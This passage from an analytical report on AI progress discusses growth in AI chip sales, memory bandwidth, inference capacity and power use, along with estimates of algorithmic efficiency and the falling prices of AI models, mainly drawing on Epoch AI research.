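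Synthetic data also makes training compute harder to define. When a large model generates the text that a smaller one is trained on, the usual count for the smaller model leaves out the compute used to train the large model and generate the text. Sometimes another company has paid for that compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. If models rely more on synthetic data each year, growth in the compute used for final training runs will increasingly understate growth in the total compute used to produce the models.

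## Chips, memory and electric power

The same kinds of chips train models and answer customers' requests, so the supply of chips limits both. Four quantities describe this supply, and Epoch AI estimates a different growth rate for each:

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | about 6×, then 2.5×/year | 2023, then since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far (the installed stock) | about 3.4×/year | estimate from May 2026 |
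| Performance per dollar of new chips | 1.49×/year | 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3×/year (doubling every seven months) | since August 2024 |

### Sales, stock and the largest sites

The sales rate comes from Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and the stock rate from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The stock is the running total of past sales, so after a surge it can outgrow sales for several years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If owners retired few chips, they must have bought twice as much computing power that year as existed at the start of it. Suppose sales then grow 2.5×/year (arithmetic, with the stock at the start of 2025 set to 1):

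| Year | Stock at start | Sales | Stock at end | Growth of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 8 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6× |

The stock's growth rate tends to fall towards that of sales, and this seems to be happening already. The Russian technology site iXBT, citing Epoch AI's figures, reports that the stock grew 2.6× in peak 8-bit operations between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). The 3.4×/year rate therefore probably overstates current growth.

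The older figure of 3.3×/year since 2022 is a growth rate for sales, like the current 2.5×. Epoch AI presented it as growth in total available capacity, but the analysts fitted it to the computing power sold each quarter, according to the method Emberson quotes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*.

Epoch AI finds some evidence that sales growth has been slowing since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Shipments of Google's TPU chips have grown much faster. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase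 came from a shift to more powerful models. For comparison, the world's stock was about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

All of these estimates count chips sold, including some that buyers have not yet installed. The largest data centre by installed chips is now Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In September 2024 the largest was the company's earlier site, Colossus 1, with 100,000, according to Epoch AI.

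The record may grow more slowly from here. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If Hyperion holds the record then, growth works out to about 2.2× a year, whereas doubling every seven months would take the record to about 6 million by that date. Another site could still overtake Hyperion, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so its builders would need to have started already.

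### What a dollar buys

To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI takes all the chips sold in a quarter and divides their combined performance by their combined price:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)

Performance here is peak operations per second times the number of bits in each operand, so using shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The resulting average, weighted by spending, has grown 1.49×/year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×.

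The growth was far from steady. Performance per dollar rose only 6%/year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's quarterly data also make it possible to separate growth in spending from growth in what the money bought (averages and products are arithmetic):

| Quarter | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Performance bought (product) |
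| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| Q1 2024 | 22.4 | 0.94 | 21 |
| Q1 2025 | 42.0 | 1.60 | 67 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 2.32 | 140 |

Almost all of the sixfold increase in 2023 came from spending, which grew 5.9× between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, while performance per dollar grew 3%. From then until the end of 2025, spending grew about 1.8×/year and performance per dollar about 1.7×/year, so each accounts for roughly half the growth in computing power. Together, these rates imply growth of about 2.9×/year. This is higher than the 2.5×/year sales rate, probably because it is based on a different measure of performance and excludes 2026.

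A rate from a three-year window with one big generation change could easily be a fluke, but a longer comparison is somewhat reassuring. Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI puts the gain in performance per dollar at 37 times, which also works out to 1.49×/year over about nine years.

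The prices are the weaker part of the data. Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips, so it misses later discounts. It prices Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. At these prices, a dollar buys 2.5 times as much performance from Google's TPU v6e as from Nvidia's GB300, partly because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. If Google and Amazon took a larger share of production, average performance per dollar would rise even if the chips didn't improve.

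### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Peak FLOP/s leaves out data movement, which often takes longer than the arithmetic when a chip answers requests.

A model answers in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In both stages, the chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. It does this once for the whole prompt during prefill, but must repeat it for every token during decode.

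The memory in question is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and its bandwidth is the amount of data it can deliver per second. Epoch AI estimates the length of each stage with a simple rule:

time = the larger of (FLOP needed / FLOP/s) and (bytes moved / bandwidth)

The rule uses the longer of the arithmetic and loading times instead of their sum because a chip can do arithmetic on one part of the model while loading the next. Often one time is so much longer than the other that the sum would be about the same.

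Take a single H100, which has a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *Chip Specifications*, a table from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It runs an invented model with 50 billion parameters of one byte each, for one user who sends a 2,000-token prompt. Each token needs about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 10¹¹ FLOP, and each trip moves 50 gigabytes (arithmetic, leaving out smaller costs):

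| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the whole prompt | 101 ms | 15 ms | 101 ms |
| Writing one token | 0.05 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |

While the model generates text, the arithmetic circuits are in use about 0.3% of the time. A chip with twice the FLOP/s would process the prompt in half the time but generate text no faster. The H200 is a version of the H100 with faster memory (4.8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*) and would generate a token in about 10 ms.

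Companies recover most of this idle capacity by serving many users at once, since the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. In the example, arithmetic would take as long as data movement at about 300 users. But each user also needs a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to compute them again. The chip has to read that user's whole cache for every new token, so long conversations add data movement that users can't share.

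Epoch AI worked through a realistic case, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running the open model Kimi K2.6. It assumed prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and let the rack process one batch of prompts while it wrote the answers to another. For B simultaneous users, the time in milliseconds is:

the larger of 1.5B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5B (data movement)

Data movement and arithmetic take equal time at about 870 users. Below that number, data movement limits speed, and the rack spends much of the 869 ms loading parameters whether it has ten users or 800. Arithmetic becomes the limit above 870, so adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

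Speculative decoding is a software technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each read of the large model's parameters can yield more than one token. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Real systems also run below their specified peak speeds. Epoch AI fitted its mathematical model to 111 test runs and found that they achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure is also lowered by time spent passing data between chips.

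With these corrections, Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The output differs by a factor of 40 even though the chips and their peak FLOP/s are the same.

### Total bandwidth and the memory wall

Because memory is often the limiting factor, Epoch AI also tracks total memory bandwidth. By its count, the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second, and the total has grown 4.1× per year.

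The calculation multiplies the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together. Epoch AI used press reports and company statements to estimate the H200's share, and estimated that it rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. It is also uncertain which versions of other chips sold best, but the growth rate only varies between 4.0× and 4.5× as a result.

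This fast growth seems to contradict an older worry, known as the memory wall, that memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, memory bandwidth per chip doubled every 4.1 years (about 1.18×/year) and arithmetic performance every 2.3 years (about 1.35×/year).

The two findings are compatible because one describes a typical chip and the other a growing fleet. Buying twice as many identical chips doubles both total bandwidth and total computing power, so the number of chips can't explain why total bandwidth has grown faster. At the old per-chip rates, a fleet whose computing power grew 3.4×/year would have gained only about 3.0×/year in bandwidth (our calculation).

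The rest of the explanation is that recent chips broke with the old pattern of arithmetic speed growing faster than memory bandwidth. Bandwidth rose from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to 4.8 on the H200 and 8 on the B200, the first Blackwell chip, and buyers moved to the newer models quickly. The old pattern still holds in some cases, though. A rack of GB300 chips has 50% more peak 4-bit arithmetic than a rack of GB200s but the same bandwidth.

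Memory has also taken a growing share of chip makers' spending on AI chip components, rising from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, Epoch AI estimates. AI chips used over 90% of the HBM made in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026. Other buyers now use so little HBM that further growth in bandwidth depends almost entirely on how fast manufacturers can make more.

### The Inference Performance Index

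Neither FLOP/s nor bandwidth alone predicts how much work a chip can handle, so Epoch AI built the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which combines them with other properties. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index on 9 November. The IPI estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once on one standard workload, modelled on an AI agent deep into a long task. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens.

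The score depends on a chip's arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, speed of communication with other chips, and ability to work with low-precision numbers, which take fewer bits to store and move. Memory size matters because the caches have to fit. Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so 262,000 tokens would need about 9.2 gigabytes. After loading the model, a GB200 rack would have room for about 1,400 caches of that size and a GB300 rack for about 2,200 (our calculation), even though the racks have the same bandwidth. When the caches don't fit, operators have to move some of them to slower memory or disks. SemiAnalysis describes this as a central problem in serving agents.

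In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (18 November), Li combined the index with chip sales and estimated the 4.6× growth in agentic inference capacity given in the first section (90% interval 4.2× to 5.1×). Peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Most of the difference came from Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak computing power. On the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200.

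The 4.6× figure applies to this workload, and a test with short prompts and little cached text would give a different number. It also measures potential output, which chips may not reach in practice. When Epoch AI compared the index with actual results for the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The growth rate would still be correct if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but software for newer chips is often less mature, so real capacity may have grown by less.

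Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the stock can't keep growing 4.6×/year if sales grow 3.3×. The next generation of chips is also a smaller improvement, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform offering about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. In May, Epoch AI had modelled inference capacity as growing 3.4×/year for a fixed model and prompt length, because it expected arithmetic, the slower-growing resource, to eventually limit growth. That estimate may be more accurate in the long run, since the 4.6× comes from a year in which buyers were replacing one generation of chips with a far better one.

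### Power and electricity

Power has grown more slowly than computing. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled data on more than 500 AI supercomputers, large clusters of chips that work together, from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5×/year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year, according to Epoch AI's summary. (The match with the 2.5×/year growth in chip sales is a coincidence, as the two rates describe different things over different periods.)

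Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that the number of chips in these clusters grew 1.6×/year. Dividing the growth rates of cluster performance and power by this rate gives growth of about 1.56×/year in performance per chip and about 1.25×/year in power per chip. Dividing the first result by the second gives growth of about 1.25×/year in performance per watt.

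Individual chips show the same improvement. Epoch AI lists each chip's rated power and its computing power in H100-equivalents (last column is arithmetic):

| Chip | Rated power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 0.32 | 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1 | 700 |
| Google TPU v5e | 225 W | 0.20 | 1,130 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 0.93 | 410 |

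In both families, the newer chip draws more power but does far more computing. Smaller transistors use less energy for each operation, and chips increasingly work with numbers that have fewer bits, which need simpler circuits. A data centre that replaced its A100s with H100s could get about 1.8 times as much computing from the same power supply. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew around 4× each year, which means about a third more computing per watt each year.

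Power use is still growing quickly despite these efficiency gains. If the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 and efficiency improved by a quarter to a third, the power needed to run it grew 2.3× to 2.4× (calculated from these figures). In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the installed chips needed over 10 gigawatts in total, about twice what New York City uses. By July, an overview listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power used by AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's use.

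Total electricity use by data centres has risen far less, from an estimated 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 to 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.17×. This total includes storage, websites, business software and everything else data centres do. Chips that drew 10 gigawatts all year would use 88 TWh, less than a fifth of the 2025 total, so even rapid growth in AI's consumption raises the total only modestly. As AI's share rises, the total will grow at a rate closer to that of AI's own power use.

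## Getting the same result from less compute

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much the training compute needed for a fixed result falls over time. If it grows 3×/year, a result that takes 9 units of compute today will take 3 units in a year and 1 in two years. The gains come from new model designs and training procedures. Most estimates also include gains from better training data, because researchers can't easily separate them out.

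Analysts often combine this measure with the amount of computation in a training run:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If physical compute grows 5× per year and efficiency 3× per year, effective compute grows 15× per year. A developer using last year's methods would then need 15 times last year's compute to match this year's model. Multiplying the rates assumes they are independent. If some methods save more compute in larger training runs, part of the efficiency gain comes from scaling up and would stop if compute stopped growing.

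The first measurements came from image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 well-known image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× per year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such estimates depend heavily on the level of performance chosen as the target. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. Early methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, and then nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms.

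### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The best-known figure for language models, about 3×/year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They took the loss formula that the Chinchilla team had fitted and let better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

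loss = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is time in years, and n and d are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters (N) and data (D). The formula omits the unavoidable error E, which the researchers could not estimate well. Compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the combined rate n + d. In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grows 2.7× per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

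Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000×, which is larger than any Ho and colleagues observed in their data. Compute and methods improved together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have biased the result substantially. A later recalculation with updated data gave the same central estimate but a wider interval, from 1.5× to 64× per year.

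A newer estimate uses the method behind the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the relationship between ability and training compute is a straight line:

ability = k · ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family share a training recipe, so differences in their ability should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. The researchers then subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of other leading models and found that b had risen by 0.297 a year.

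This result has two readings. With compute held fixed, better methods would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year, roughly half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With ability held fixed, the compute required falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×/year. Because k is in the exponent's denominator, modest differences in its value have a large effect on the second figure:

| Family used to find k | k | Gain in ability at fixed compute, per year | Fall in compute at fixed ability, per year |
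| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

Each family contains only four models. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. A fit to the models with the best methods at each date, instead of those with the highest ability, gave about 9× per year.

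The highest of the main estimates, 16× to 60×/year, comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on Artificial Analysis's index for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score threshold, he picked the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median threshold gave 16×/year. An average weighted by his judgement of each threshold's reliability gave 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

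Estimates for individual thresholds ranged from 2× to about 30,000× per year. The top figure comes from six models released over seven months, beginning with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less. The drop mostly reflects an inefficient starting point, since methods did not improve that much in a week. When Scher excluded Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell to 44× per year while the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's overall estimate is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

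Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 on the index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training, give or take a factor of ten. That is a twentieth of the estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025. A critic who thought his method unreliable still forecast a 13-fold fall in training compute. Both forecasts are harder to check because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index.

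Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including post-training, is 10×/year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. An estimate from inference prices is lower, at about 3×/year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4×/year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

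### Catching up is easier than going first

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a result falls once a model has achieved it. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help leading developers reach new results. Measuring it requires estimating what older methods would have achieved with today's compute, because nobody ran them at that scale.

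Catching up is easier partly because researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and because competitors can see from a published result which approach is worth pursuing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies likewise built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1.

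A follower can also train a small model to imitate the leader's larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and used only 3% as much training compute. DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, though, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. The usual count leaves out BERT's training and gives a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Distillation produced a smaller model that was cheaper to run, but it did not reduce the total compute needed to reach that level of ability for the first time.

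Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify from their main estimate. Scher included them, arguing that later developers can use existing models. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. A government that wants to know how soon a small company could match today's best model should include distillation, while someone forecasting the next frontier model should exclude it, because its savings depend on a better model already existing.

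Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to inference. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of roughly 40× per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses many more tokens and costs more to run on the same tests. Estimates that count only training compute leave out this increase. Without the additional training for reasoning and conversation, the two models were about equally capable.

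### Better data counts as an algorithm

At 10×/year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two models' designs are not that different. Most of the gain may have come from data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for gains that more compute doesn't explain. Developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and synthetic text, often aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

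Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea for the years 2019 to 2025. They chose an open model recipe and a public text collection for each year, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ran from OpenWebText, which contains web pages popular on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered from a far larger set of pages with a trained classifier. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests because prediction error on different texts is not comparable.

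At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to the newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipe as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× per year, which compounds to about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement, so the gains overlap.

The experiment supports the claim about data, but only at a tiny scale. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of each page matters more than for a large one. Frontier developers also need so much text that strict filtering would force them to repeat the same pages many times. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which probably explains why the Pile, a collection rich in code, patents and scientific papers, scored worse than the older OpenWebText. Many innovations in model design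 help by keeping large training runs stable, which small runs cannot show. Patel and Han therefore expected a lower rate than the usual 3×/year.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the proportion of compute an improvement saves can differ between small and large training runs, although most estimates assume it is the same. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, including the Transformer, the design that most language models now use. Most of these changes individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

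The researchers then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading earlier design, over a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at a low level of performance and 29× at a higher one. This is what happens when loss falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to C^(−a) for the Transformer and C^(−b) for the LSTM, with a larger than b. An LSTM trained with compute C then needs more than a Transformer of equal performance by a factor proportional to

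C^(1 − b/a)

so the advantage grows with C even if nobody invents anything new. Extending the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gave this breakdown of the gains since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Move from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between parameters and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7× |
| All other changes | 2.6× |
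| Total | about 3,360×, or 2.1×/year |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both bring larger savings in larger runs. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain was only about 20×. Large developers have therefore benefited much more than small ones from the same published methods.

The choice of reference model can determine whether there is any measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always twice as high. The 63% growth comes entirely from increasing compute.

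The conclusion depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the researchers had to extend the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain when they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. But they did not test improvements in data, and they searched less thoroughly for the best way to train large LSTMs than the field has for Transformers. Scale also can't explain everything. In the Epoch AI article, Ho notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

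### Differences between developers

Efficiency varies widely even among models released at the same time. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 non-reasoning models from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, came from training compute, the release period and the developer, and treated the remainder as specific to the model.

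Each effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789, so an effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/0.789). Models in the last period had an advantage of 0.692 over those in the first, equivalent to 7.5× as much compute. This shared progress works out to about 3.5× per year between the midpoints of the two periods. That rate is uncertain, however, because the middle period's advantage was already 0.702, so the whole gain appeared between the first and middle periods.

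The gaps between developers were much larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect its Phi series of small models, which Millidge cites as an example of what synthetic data can do. Gaps within a single company were nearly as wide. After adjusting for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that difference is real skill or luck, and some comes from errors in the data and from models built for purposes other than multiple-choice tests.

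These gaps make trends in efficiency hard to interpret. If the early models in a dataset come from an inefficient company and the later ones from an efficient company, the fitted line will show rapid progress even if neither company has improved. A line through the most efficient model at each date is especially prone to error, because a model can appear to be the most efficient just because its compute was underestimated.

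Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The top model's compute rose an estimated 5,000-fold between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high because it relies on an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known run. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the increase works out to at most about 630-fold. Compute would still have grown much more than shared efficiency, and the researchers reached the same conclusion after removing every model whose compute estimate came from that source.

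For less capable models, the compute major developers needed to score 15% on the test, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. In this case, about half of the gain came from shared progress and half from advantages particular to the developer.

### Has efficiency grown faster than compute?

The estimates fall on both sides of the 5×/year growth in frontier training compute. The last column shows how fast effective compute would grow if efficiency and compute were independent (arithmetic):

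| Estimate | Models from | Growth in efficiency | Range given | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.57×/year | 1.49× to 1.65× (one standard deviation) | 8×/year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1×/year | none | 11×/year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 2.7×/year | 1.8× to 6.3× | 14×/year |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | 3.5×/year | none | 18×/year |
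| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | 6×/year | 1× to 50× | 30×/year |
| Scher, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16× to 57×/year | 2× to 200× (overall view) | 80× to 285×/year |

For pre-training up to 2023, compute probably grew faster than efficiency. The training compute of notable models rose 4.1× per year from 2010 to May 2024, compared with 2.1× to 2.7× per year for efficiency. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed 60–95% of the improvement in text prediction to larger models and datasets.

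More recently, the contributions of compute and better methods have been closer to equal. In the Rosetta Stone formula, growth of 5×/year in compute adds k · ln 5 to ability each year. With the average k, that is 0.27 units, compared with 0.30 from better methods (all figures here are calculated). Compute contributes more with the Llama 2 slope, 0.32 to 0.26, but methods contribute much more with the Llama 3.1 slope, 0.40 to 0.19, so four models from one company are enough to change which contributes more.

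Catch-up progress has almost certainly been faster than compute growth, since even Scher's median is three times the compute growth rate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, so it can't be added to compute growth to explain new abilities at the frontier.

Whether efficiency is growing faster than compute also depends on which compute series is used. For most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, compute grew by less than 1.6×/year, so efficiency growth of even 3×/year would outpace it. Part of the efficiency gain in those years was the roughly tenfold reduction in pre-training compute that came with reasoning models. A one-time gain of that size greatly raises the annual growth rate over a short period but doesn't affect growth afterwards.

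## The falling price of a fixed ability and the rising cost of the best result

When developers learn to get the same result from less compute, competition usually leads them to pass some of the saving on to customers. Cheaper computing and thinner profit margins also lower prices, so a falling price reflects several kinds of progress. "The price of AI" can mean the price of a token, the price of a fixed capability (a given benchmark score) or the cost of the best result (running the top-scoring model of the day), and one can fall while another rises.

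The cost of any task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so the second number can rise faster than the first one falls. Here is an invented case:

| | Last year's best model | This year's best model | This year's cheap model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Tokens per problem | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
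| Cost per problem | $0.10 | $1.00 | $0.02 |
| Score | 40% | 70% | 40% |

The best model's tokens now cost a tenth as much, but it uses 100 times as many, so the best result costs 10 times as much. Getting a score of 40% costs a fifth of what it did last year.

### Token prices at a fixed score

Even with no adjustment for ability, token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, according to Du (2026) in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. That works out to 2.9×/year. Prices fall more slowly within a market tier, halving every 1.10 years for economy models (1.9×/year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones (1.6×/year). The overall decline is probably larger because it compares expensive early models with cheap tiers that developers added later.

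In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed level of ability fell. They took a well-known model's benchmark score as a milestone, looked for cheaper models that matched or beat it, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price per token. Across six benchmarks, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the milestone.

One milestone was GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. These are the models that successively lowered its price:

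| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level or better | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40× per year, while a calculation from only the first and last prices gives 27× per year. Neither rate describes the whole period well, because almost all of the fall took place in the first 14 months and then the price barely moved. The milestone is also low, since guessing would score about 25%.

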